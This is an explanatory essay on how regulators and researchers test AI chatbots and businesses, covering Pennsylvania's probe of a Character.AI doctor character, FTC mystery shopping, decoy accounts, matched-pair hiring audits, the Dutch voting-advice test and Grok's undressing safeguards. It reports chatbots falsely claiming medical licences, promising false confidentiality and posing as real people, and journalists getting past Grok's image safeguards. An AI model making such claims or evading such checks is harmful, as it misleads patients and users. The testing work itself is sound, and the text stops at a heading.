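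The objection that the investigator led the chatbot is a weak answer to the state's charge, even where it is accurate. Patients have good reason to ask whether a doctor is licensed, and the true answer here was no. If a human impostor had said yes, it would be a poor defence that the patient had asked. The objection carries more weight against a claim about how often the chatbot lies about being licensed, because few users may ask. It would also defeat a claim that the chatbot volunteers false credentials, if it gives them only on request.

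Some characters do claim credentials without being asked. In a complaint about therapy chatbots, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted a Character.AI character called "Therapist" that opened a chat by saying it had worked in therapy since 1999 and was a licensed professional. The tester cannot have prompted that claim, but a character's creator can write its greeting, so a person may have written the claim rather than the model. A greeting written in advance is good evidence that every new user sees the false claim, but it also supports the company's argument that the users who create characters are responsible.

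An agency can measure how much the wording of its questions affects the answers by varying it. It could ask "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" in one set of new chats, "What are your qualifications?" in another, and "You're not licensed here, are you?" in a third. If the chatbot claims a licence in all three, the wording is not the cause. The agency could also put the first question to characters who are not doctors. If a pirate character also claims a medical licence, the model is probably agreeing with whatever it is asked, and the problem extends well beyond characters like Emilie.

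### The court and the bankruptcy

The Commonwealth Court is not known to have ruled on any of this. The Shapiro Administration said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but none has been reported.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but US law lets governments continue suits that enforce their regulatory powers, as long as they don't collect money judgments. Pennsylvania is asking for a court order and no money, so its case can probably continue.

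The sale of the business is a bigger problem for the state. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the website, apps, brand and AI models, at over $32 million in cash plus other consideration. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

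If the court approves the sale, Pennsylvania will be suing a company that no longer runs the chatbots. The buyer will also have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but the state may have to add the buyer to the case or sue again. For a new suit, the state would have to test the chatbots again, because a conversation from the spring of 2026 would not show what the characters say under the new owner.

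The company says that adult users' chat histories will go to the buyer along with their accounts, but that under-18 users' accounts and data will not. Most of Emilie's logs would therefore end up with a business that Pennsylvania has not sued, so the state would be wise to ask the bankruptcy court to have this evidence preserved.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose office is separate from the Department of State, has joined the bankruptcy case. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists Pennsylvania's among 40 attorneys general who reserved their right to challenge any sale. Their notice relies partly on *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a published test of therapist characters on the service. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports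 that the notice quotes one character promising a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The states don't need a failure rate to challenge that promise, because it contradicts the company's own privacy policy, which lets the company use what people type.

### Funeral homes, video games and films

American agencies used undercover shoppers long before chatbots existed. FTC investigators have posed as customers at funeral homes since the 1990s. The agency's Funeral Rule requires a funeral home to give an itemised price list to anyone who asks in person about arrangements or prices, so the shopper asks and notes whether the home provides one. In the sweeps of the 2010s, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the homes typically failed. The FTC often let them enter a three-year training programme instead of facing a lawsuit.

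The rule also requires funeral homes to give prices over the telephone. In January 2024 the FTC announced that its staff had called more than 250 homes in its first undercover phone sweep. It sent warning letters to 39, most of which had refused to answer questions about prices or had quoted different prices for identical services. Callers could detect inconsistent prices only by getting at least two quotes from the same home.

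In a different series of tests, between 2000 and 2013, the FTC had a contractor send 13- to 16-year-olds, without a parent, to try to buy video games rated M (for ages 17 and over), tickets to R-rated films and other restricted entertainment. The teenagers reported whether anyone had asked their age and whether they had managed to buy the item. In 2000, 85 per cent were able to buy the games and 46 per cent the film tickets. By the survey published in 2013, those figures had fallen to 13 and 24 per cent.

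These ratings are voluntary industry codes, so selling a game to a fourteen-year-old did not usually break any law. The FTC was measuring how well retailers followed their own industry's standards. It could track the trend because it kept the shoppers' ages, the task and the definition of failure much the same across surveys. The percentages describe shops as a group, and a single visit is little evidence of how often a particular shop sells to children.

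Pennsylvania's test had some of the same strengths. The investigator behaved as a customer might, and failure was easy to identify because the chatbot either claimed a licence or did not. The state could check any such claim against its own register. But the department describes no fixed script, standard report form or repeat visits, and it reports on one character, whereas the FTC sampled many businesses.

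A chatbot is easier to test this way than a funeral home, because every run can use exactly the same words and no receptionist will recognise the caller. Pennsylvania could take the first 50 doctor characters that its search returns, open ten new chats with each, and send the same five messages every time. Two people could score the 500 transcripts separately by a rule written in advance. The results would show how many of the characters claim a state licence at least once and how often each one does. They would be far better evidence for an order covering the whole service, although they would not give the rate at which ordinary users encounter such claims, because some characters are far more popular than others and most users do not follow a script.

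### New Mexico's decoy children

No court has yet decided how much weight to give the Pennsylvania investigator's conversation with the chatbot, but New Mexico has already taken undercover evidence to trial in a social media case. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after investigators opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for fictional children aged 14 and under. The investigators recorded the sexual material and the messages from adults that reached those accounts.

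A decoy account is a form of mystery shopping that can last for months. The investigator builds up a profile and a history, so the test also shows what the service recommends to that user over time, which a single visit would not.

Meta first argued that the case was barred by a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 2024, the judge let the claims against the company proceed. Around the trial, Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and making sensational arguments.

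Snap, the maker of Snapchat, challenged New Mexico's decoys more directly in a separate lawsuit. The state had alleged that Snapchat suggested predatory accounts to its invented fourteen-year-old. Snap replied that the investigators had looked for accounts with obviously sexual names and sent them friend requests first. The leading-question objection is more serious here than in Pennsylvania, because if the investigator contacted an account first, the evidence does not support a charge that the app recommended it. The agency's best protection is a complete record of its clicks and searches.

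Meta lost the New Mexico case in the trial court. A jury returned a $375 million verdict in 2026, and in August a judge added $567 million for measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million. A $25 billion order against Meta in October followed a different New Mexico verdict, about Facebook users' privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

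It is hard to tell how much the decoys contributed, because jurors also saw Meta's internal documents and heard from former employees. Law360 describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, and a decoy account cannot show what a company knew or hid. The case does show that a state can build a lawsuit around undercover accounts and win, but New Mexico also had a great deal of evidence from inside the company, and Pennsylvania has so far described no such evidence.

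ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, also used decoy child accounts, run by adults, on Character.AI. It logged 173 instances of what it classed as emotional manipulation and addiction, including characters that insisted they were real people. Such counts are harder to interpret than New Mexico's because a chatbot is mostly replying to what the tester has just typed, whereas a stranger on Facebook can write to a decoy that has only posted a school photograph. A count of a chatbot's bad replies therefore means little without the messages that came before them.

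## BancorpSouth and hiring software: testing with matched pairs

The answer a chatbot or bank clerk gives depends partly on what the tester says. A matched-pair test reduces this problem by having both testers tell nearly the same story. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees consumer lending, used the method on BancorpSouth, a bank based in Tupelo, Mississippi. The Bureau had never before used testers to support a charge of discrimination, although the Justice Department and fair-housing groups had done so for decades.

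### The visits to the bank

In each test, the Bureau sent a Black tester and a white tester to the same branch within ten days of each other. Both posed as first-time homebuyers and asked the same loan officer what they could borrow. According to the complaint that the Bureau and the Justice Department filed in June 2016, each Black tester had slightly better finances than the white tester, with a higher credit score and income, more money for a down payment and less debt. The bank therefore could not attribute worse treatment of the Black testers to their finances.

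The clearest difference was in Madison, Alabama. A loan officer told the Black tester, whose credit score was 625, that "normally they want you to have a 640", and steered her towards a more expensive loan. Nine days later the same officer told the white tester, whose score was 622, that the minimum was 620 and that every loan programme was open. The bank's guidelines set the minimum at 620.

In Birmingham, a loan officer told both testers that they would qualify for a $200,000 home. She then invited the white tester to call if she found a house for $235,000, but gave the Black tester a figure of $210,000. In Memphis, an officer let the white tester's debts reach 52 per cent of income and the Black tester's only 50. An officer in Tupelo recommended three estate agents to the white tester and told the Black tester to "get a good realtor".

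The Madison result is stronger evidence than the Memphis one. The Madison officer misstated a written rule to only one of the two customers, whereas the Memphis officer may have remembered a limit loosely on two different days. The agencies do not describe sending two white testers to the same officer, which would have shown how much an officer's answers vary when race is the same. Two testers also differ in more than race, and a chattier one might well get more advice about estate agents. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Reach Settlement with BancorpSouth Bank* says six branches were tested, but the complaint describes only four. The other two may have shown no difference.

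### What the bank's records added

The agencies had much more evidence than the tests. They analysed the bank's loan data with regression, a statistical method that let them compare Black and white applicants in similar positions. They allege that from 2011 to 2013 one department refused Black applicants first mortgages 2.2 times as often as it would have if they had been white. They say that because of their race, over 300 people were refused loans and over 900 paid more for them. They also had a recording of a 2012 staff meeting at which a manager said staff must turn down minority applicants within 21 days, a limit that did not apply to white applicants.

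The tests showed how staff treated people who asked about a mortgage and might never apply, which loan data could not show. They do not confirm the refusal rates, because the testers visited a different part of the bank. They went to the Mortgage Department, where software made nearly all the credit decisions, while the refusal figures come from the Community Banking Department, where loan officers had wide discretion. None of the counts in the complaint rests on the tests alone.

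BancorpSouth settled for $10.6 million. That included $4 million in loan subsidies for minority neighbourhoods, $2.78 million for Black customers whom the bank had allegedly refused or overcharged, and a $3 million penalty. The *Consent Order* (2016) also required the bank to adopt policies for giving equal information and help to everyone who asks about a mortgage, the conduct the testers had examined. The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court made no finding of fact, so no judge evaluated the tests.

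The US Supreme Court ruled on testers in 1982, in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester for a fair-housing group, alleged that a landlord told her four times that it had no apartments, while telling white testers that it did. The court held that a tester in her position could sue even if she expected a lie and did not want an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. Her white colleague, who had been told the truth, could not sue as a tester. Coleman's claim as a tester failed because she filed it too late. The case reached the court before anyone had presented evidence, so the court did not decide how much a test proves.

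### Sending the same file twice

To test hiring software, an investigator makes two copies of a CV, changes the name on one, and submits them as separate applications for the same job. The investigator then repeats this with many CVs and several names for each group. Testing software this way avoids the problem of human testers having different manners. The investigator can also submit exactly the same file again to see whether the answer changes, a check that is impossible with human testers.

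That check matters because many newer tools use language models, whose output can vary randomly from run to run. If a tool advances a borderline CV in 70 per cent of runs, whatever the name, two submissions of the same file will get different answers 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If one copy has a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name, only the white-named copy will advance in 21 per cent of pairs. An investigator who ran a single pair could therefore mistake chance for discrimination. Submitting each copy 20 times would probably reveal the mistake, because both would advance about 14 times.

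*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measured this instability by scoring unchanged CVs in seven runs. It then counted how many of the five candidates with the best average scores were missing from each run's top five.

Repeating the files does not help if the comparison is wrong. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put six names on each profile, covering three racial groups and two genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an earlier draft, they found that this gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical file, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is usually larger than the gap between two, even by chance. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is about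 2.25 without any discrimination, so chance accounted for nearly all of the 2.4. The fair comparison for six names is six runs of an identical file.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an investigator submits 200 CVs, each once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one:

| | Black-named copy advanced | Black-named copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named copy advanced | 120 | 21 |
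| White-named copy rejected | 9 | 50 |

The tool advanced 141 of the 200 white-named copies and 129 of the 200 Black-named ones, a gap of six percentage points. Both copies got the same result in 170 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the 30 discordant pairs, in which only one copy advanced. That was the white-named copy in 21 pairs and the Black-named copy in 9, which gives (21 − 9) ÷ 200 = 6 per cent.

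If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one group as the other, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9, in either direction, about 4 per cent of the time. A 21 to 9 split is therefore some evidence that the names mattered, though not overwhelming, while a 16 to 14 split would be no evidence.

With larger numbers, statisticians use a shortcut called McNemar's test. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs, the formula is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). Here it gives 11² ÷ 30, or about 4.0. Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

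A tool's random variation adds discordant pairs to both sides about equally. It can hide a real preference, but over many pairs it rarely makes a strong one appear where none exists. A large study can therefore detect a preference by running each CV once. An agency that wants to show how the tool treats one CV has to run that CV more than once.

### What paired studies of AI models have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job adverts, and asked whether to advance each one to a phone screen. Within a pair, only the name differed. Four of the models show how much the results varied:

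| Model | Only white-named candidate advanced | Only Black-named candidate advanced | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favouring white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favouring Black names |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.60, favouring Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14, consistent with chance |

GPT-5.4-mini treated the two candidates differently in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, 1,775 against 1,396, but those pairs were almost evenly split. It rejected only the Black candidate in 871 and only the other candidate in 904. McNemar's formula gives about 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Lawyers on each side could cite hundreds of GPT-5.4-mini pairs that supported their case, but neither set alone would show which group the model favoured.

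None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. An agency that looked only for bias against Black applicants could miss a newer model's bias in their favour.

Gao and colleagues ran each file once at temperature zero and treated the answers as fixed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. Without repeat runs, no one can tell how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 disagreements came from the names.

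Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, candidates with Black-sounding names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference is in the same direction as most of the results from Gao and colleagues, but it was too small to pass the corrected threshold.

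The design of the test affected the rankings about as much as race did. When models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places, comparable to the largest demographic effect. When the four candidates were copies of one CV that differed only in name, or only in a hobby, the models always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually identified it as a fairness test. An investigator should therefore submit the copies separately, or hide them among other candidates and vary the order.

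### What a name signals

The main objection to these studies is that names can suggest social class and familiarity as well as race. Morla and colleagues concede this, and that no test based on names can fully separate these signals. When they checked how the names in their study came across, perceived class correlated with perceived race, so a software company could argue that its tool reacted to class rather than race.

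That argument weakens a claim about why the tool treated two candidates differently, but not the evidence that it did. Applicants with those names would still lose out. An agency that needs to prove the reason could repeat the test with a different signal of race, such as membership in a Black professional association, and see whether the result holds.

Adding any name to a CV can also change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs without names and found that one Gemini model scored one of them higher than the same CV with either a man's or a woman's name. A tester who compared only the woman's version with the nameless one might have mistaken this for bias against women.

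Companies may answer that their software removes names before scoring candidates. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still infer a candidate's ethnic and cultural background from the rest of the CV, but it detected no resulting difference in how they screened candidates. Neither the removal of names nor a model's ability to infer background shows whether a tool discriminates.

These researchers all tested models rather than finished hiring products, so their results, like API tests of a chatbot, are only leads. With hiring software, the employer also decides what score is good enough.

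### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City regulates hiring software mainly through published documents. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

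In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, and staff routed only three correctly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

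The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department read the companies' documents poorly. It does not mean that 17 tools discriminated, because both teams reviewed what employers had published, and neither review showed how a tool would treat two equally qualified applicants.

A bias audit under the law compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. But the gap may exist because the men who applied were better qualified. A tool that marks women down could also select equal shares of men and women if the women were better qualified. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by holding qualifications constant. *Null Compliance* (2024) adds that the required audits cover only race and gender, so they would not reveal a tool that marked down older applicants.

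An agency also cannot tell from published documents whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which depends on how recruiters use the score. Two employers with identical websites could buy the same software, and one might reject everyone who scores below 70 while the other barely looks at the score.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that students searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The other employers may have been breaking the law, but they may also have used no such tool, or used one in a way the law does not cover. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), likewise noted that the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

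Sending matched applications to an employer would solve only part of this, because a recruiter, rather than the software, may have chosen which applicant to call. The department would need access to the software with the employer's settings to test it, and contracts, cut-off scores and logs to decide whether the law applies. It would also have to know which employers use which tools. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, faces the same problem. It wrote in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that there is only a limited public overview of the AI systems available for recruitment and of the organisations that use them.

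## The Dutch voting-advice test: one script, many simulated voters

The Dutch authority may not know which employers use hiring software, but it can test chatbots directly because they are open to anyone. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (made by the French company Mistral) and warned people not to ask them how to vote. The test used scripted probing with a large set of invented voters. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first.

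### Building a voter

Many Dutch voters use the websites StemWijzer and Kieskompas to compare their views with the parties'. A user answers about 30 policy questions. The makers have already recorded each party's position on each question, so the site can calculate which parties agree with the user most. Neither site relies on AI to do this.

A tester can use these records to invent voters by copying a party's answers, perhaps changing a few, to create a person who ought to match that party. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, reported that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reported 1,500 fictitious profiles and said the chatbots had to name the three best-matching parties.

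The two counts do not seem to agree. Parliament had 15 parties, so 200 profiles for each would make 3,000, twice the other figure. Perhaps the authority made 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting aids, but neither account explains the difference. Either number is large enough that chance would hardly affect the main result.

More importantly, the authority's press release does not specify the model versions, whether the authority used the apps or the API, or whether it ran each profile more than once. Repetition probably matters least of these because, as in the hiring tests, running each profile once can reveal a skew across a large set of profiles.

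The access route could change the result substantially. A voter who uses the app may get an answer based on a web search, which could turn up the parties' manifestos or even StemWijzer. A model reached through the API without search has only what it retained from training. Wang and colleagues found that apps sometimes did better than APIs and sometimes worse, so the app would not necessarily do better here. If a company replies that it has since replaced the model, an outsider also cannot check this without knowing which version was tested.

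### What the chatbots recommended

The two favoured parties were the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One of them came first in over 56 per cent of cases, and in more than 80 per cent for one chatbot, according to the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA.

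The chatbots put both larger and smaller rivals at a disadvantage. They chose the liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party or the animal-rights party much less often. They almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when the voter's answers exactly matched that party's views.

The 56 per cent includes some correct recommendations, because the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA was the right match for some profiles, so it is not an error rate. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, these two were the right match for 2 in 15, or about 13 per cent. Even if the chatbots got all of those right, at least 43 per cent of their recommendations sent a voter built for another party to one of these two. For the chatbot that chose them more than 80 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 67 per cent. Any recommendations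 that mixed up the other 13 parties would make the true error rates higher.

Like the broadcasters' figure that Florida cites against OpenAI, the 56 per cent is an average over four products. If each chatbot received the same profiles and one recommended either of the two parties 80 per cent of the time, the other three averaged about 48 per cent. The press release does not name the chatbot with the highest figure, so it is unclear whether that was ChatGPT. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien overstate the result in writing that the chatbots "consistently" recommended one of two parties, since about 44 per cent of the recommendations were for other parties.

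### What counts as the right answer

To call a recommendation wrong, a tester needs a reference answer, the answer the test treats as correct. The students who tested the model behind Workado's detector knew which texts a machine had written, and Pennsylvania could look up a licence number. Testers of voting advice have no comparable record of whom a person ought to vote for.

The authority used the voting aids as its reference, which works well when a profile copies a party's own answers. If an invented voter agrees with the CDA on all 30 questions and with every other party on fewer, recommending the PVV is hard to defend. The finding that some parties almost never came first is better evidence than the 56 per cent figure, because it depends less on fine judgements about which party best matches a voter.

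Mixed profiles are harder to score. Suppose a voter agrees with D66 on 22 questions and with the CDA on 21. One changed answer could reverse the order, and so could counting housing twice for a voter who cares most about it. StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask different questions and calculate the match differently, so they can disagree about the same person. A tester could score only the profiles on which both aids agree, or those with a clear winner.

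Counting only first places also treats small and large errors alike. For a voter who agrees with one party on 22 questions, recommending a party that agrees on 21 is a much smaller error than recommending one that agrees on nine. A tester could report the average gap, in number of questions agreed on, between the best-matching party and the recommended one. If the chatbots had to name three parties, second and third places matter too, because a voter who sees the CDA in second place still learns that it is an option.

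Many of the errors may have been fairly mild. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one left-wing party had taken the votes on the left and one right-wing party had taken those on the right. If so, the chatbots usually placed voters on the correct side but failed to distinguish between the parties there. A socialist and an animal-rights campaigner would then get the same advice, which is a serious fault in a voting aid, but a different one from pushing left-wing voters to the right.

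The choice of reference has another weakness. The authority judged the chatbots' voting advice against Kieskompas and StemWijzer, although it wrote that these tools do not give voting advice and only show which parties fit a user's preferences. People also vote for a leader they trust, or for a party likely to enter government. A company could argue that its chatbot had good reason to favour big parties, but it would then have to explain why the chatbot did not tell the voter that reason or ask whether it mattered to them.

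### Simulated voters and real ones

Few people paste 30 policy answers into a chatbot. A user is more likely to write that the rent is too high and ask which party would do something about it. With so little information, a chatbot might recommend the best-known parties even more often than it did in the test. Or it might ask what else matters to the user and give a better answer than the test results would suggest.

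The mix of voters was also artificial if each party had the same number of profiles. The tiny SGP would then have had as many simulated supporters as the VVD, which had led the government for more than a decade. That design can reveal which parties a chatbot overlooks, but not what share of real users get bad advice. In the election, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA won 46 of the 150 seats, or 31 per cent, so they were the right advice for a much larger share of real voters than of simulated ones. The parties that the chatbots neglected also had many real supporters. The CDA won 18 seats and D66 won 26, as many as the PVV.

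To estimate the share of users who get bad advice, the authority would have to weight each party's error rate by the share of chatbot users seeking voting advice who support that party. These users are probably younger than the electorate as a whole. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a survey in which 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 8.4 per cent of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

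Neither the survey nor the test measured whether anyone changed their vote. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-president, said in the press release that voters "may" receive advice that does not suit their preferences, which the evidence supports. Dutch News dropped the "may" and quoted her as saying that voters "are being" advised this way. The test shows that the chatbots would give such advice to someone who supplied one of the profiles.

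### Could the wording have produced the skew?

A tester can write a prompt that favours some parties without noticing. If the tester asks for the best three parties without listing all 15, the model has to supply the names, and the most written-about parties may come up first. If the tester lists them in a fixed order, the parties at the top may benefit, as the first candidate did in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests.

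The authority wrote that the same two parties kept coming up whatever the user's question or command. This suggests it tried several wordings, so one badly phrased prompt is unlikely to explain the result. Something all the prompts had in common, such as a long list of policy answers, could still have affected it.

As a control, a tester could ask for a recommendation without supplying any views. If the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA still came first, the chatbot would appear to favour them by default. A second control would put every party's positions into the prompt. If the skew then disappeared, the cause was probably that the model did not know the smaller parties' positions. Michel Schimpf took a similar approach with Wahl.Chat, a chatbot for Germany's 2025 election that drew on party manifestos. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that he thought it was less biased, but that a determined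 user could still nudge it.

The authority blamed the way chatbots work, including training data that nobody outside the companies can verify. Van der Burgt suggested that a model picks a party on the voter's side of politics that "seems like a safe choice". This explanation is plausible, because the two parties were the largest in the 2023 election and much of the text written since is about them. But it does not account for how surprisingly often the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage. A test that examines only a chatbot's answers cannot establish what in its training caused them.

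Research from Denmark makes it less likely that the Dutch script created the whole problem. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl reported that all of the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. Her team used a Danish newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 election. The chatbots generally leaned centrist or left of centre, whereas the chatbots in the Dutch test favoured one party on the far right and one on the left.

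The University of Amsterdam also supported the Dutch results, calling them "clear". Neither Dutch News nor Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quoted a reply from any of the four companies, so this section discusses objections to the script that the companies could raise, without knowing whether they have.

### Why a warning needs less proof than a fine

The authority ran the test as the Netherlands' coordinating supervisor of AI and algorithms, a role in which it looks for risks across many sectors. It wrote that it wanted to spot early trends in transparency, explainability and arbitrary results. It asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice but did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

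A warning about an election is useful only before the vote, and a mistaken one would have done voters little harm. If the true figure had been 40 per cent instead of 56, people who heeded the warning would have used StemWijzer when a chatbot might have served them almost as well. An average over four products was good enough for such a warning. The authority took some risk with its reputation, because it said a week before polling day that biased advice favoured two named parties, and a faulty script could have made it look partisan.

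To fine a company, the authority would have needed separate results for each chatbot, with the version, the dates and the full prompts and answers, and it would have had to let the company dispute them. It would also have needed a rule that the company had broken. Its power to fine comes mainly from data-protection law, and the test's simulated voters had no personal data to protect. Real users do reveal political opinions to chatbots, and European law treats these as sensitive data, but the test did not examine what the companies do with them.

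The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence how people vote. The authority argued that AI systems that give voting advice should start meeting those requirements. However, the Act classifies such systems largely by their intended purpose, and the authority itself wrote that chatbots "were not developed as voting aids". A company's lawyers would quote that statement to argue that its chatbot is not high-risk.

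Van der Burgt proposed that chatbots refuse to give voting advice, just as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. Such a rule would be much easier to enforce than a duty to give balanced advice, because an investigator would only have to check whether the chatbot recommended a party, not decide which party was right.

### What followed in 2026

No known enforcement against the four companies followed. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* (2025) lists the inquiry as concluded on the day the authority published its results. In its February 2026 review of AI, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lowered its rating of the country's rules and powers for supervising AI systems from "needs attention" to "insufficient progress".

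The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, was blunter that March, when he told a member of parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that gave unreliable information (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*). The Dutch law implementing the AI Act was still in preparation. Heerma had talked to chatbot companies about their responsibilities, partly because of the authority's test, and was considering whether the government should have any role in voting aids.

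Those questions concerned a new kind of website, which used language models to match voters with parties in the municipal elections of 18 March. Local media had found some of these sites recommending parties that were not standing or did not exist. One good recording can prove such a fault, because an agency can check the recommendation against the official list of candidates. Keus.nl, the site that attracted most of the coverage, ran on Claude. Its maker took it offline without an order from a regulator, explaining that the experiment still had too many defects, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). A site like that fits the AI Act's high-risk category more easily than ChatGPT does, since its only purpose is to help people choose a party.

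The authority also ran a second test, and the ministry's note gives 12 March as the planned date for its presentation to Heerma. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted-email company Beeble, reports that this test added Claude to the original four chatbots. Fewer than 1 per cent of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large share of the municipal vote. Beeble also ranks the chatbots by accuracy and tone but gives no figures for either, so the ranking is weak evidence.

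This second test measured a different failure in a different kind of election, so it does not show whether the skew towards the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA persisted. The authority would have to send the October profiles to the newer models with the same prompts to find out.

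## Grok: testing whether a promised fix works

Retesting is especially useful when a company says it has fixed a fault, because anyone can check that claim. In January 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X claimed such a fix after people had used Grok to digitally undress real people in photographs. Journalists and a Dutch non-profit tested the claim, and a court in Amsterdam ruled on it in March.

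### The safeguards of January 2026

On or around 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X's users could edit images posted there with Grok. Many of them used it to make sexualised pictures of women and children. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out the measures that the companies say they then took:

- 4 January: stronger safeguards against sexualised images of children;
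- 9 January: image generation for paying users only;
- 14 January: measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing;
- 20 January: tighter limits on undressing people, both on X and on Grok's website.

On 16 January the *Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper could also post the videos on X, where anyone with an account could see them within seconds.

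This does not quite prove that X's announcement two days earlier was false. X had described blocking one account from editing images, while the *Guardian* made videos, so X may have blocked the method it named and left others available. The posting is harder for X to explain, because the clip appeared on its own network without any sign of moderation.

The *Guardian*'s test also came too early to show anything about the measures of 20 January, so challenging those measures required a new test of Grok.

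### The video of 9 March

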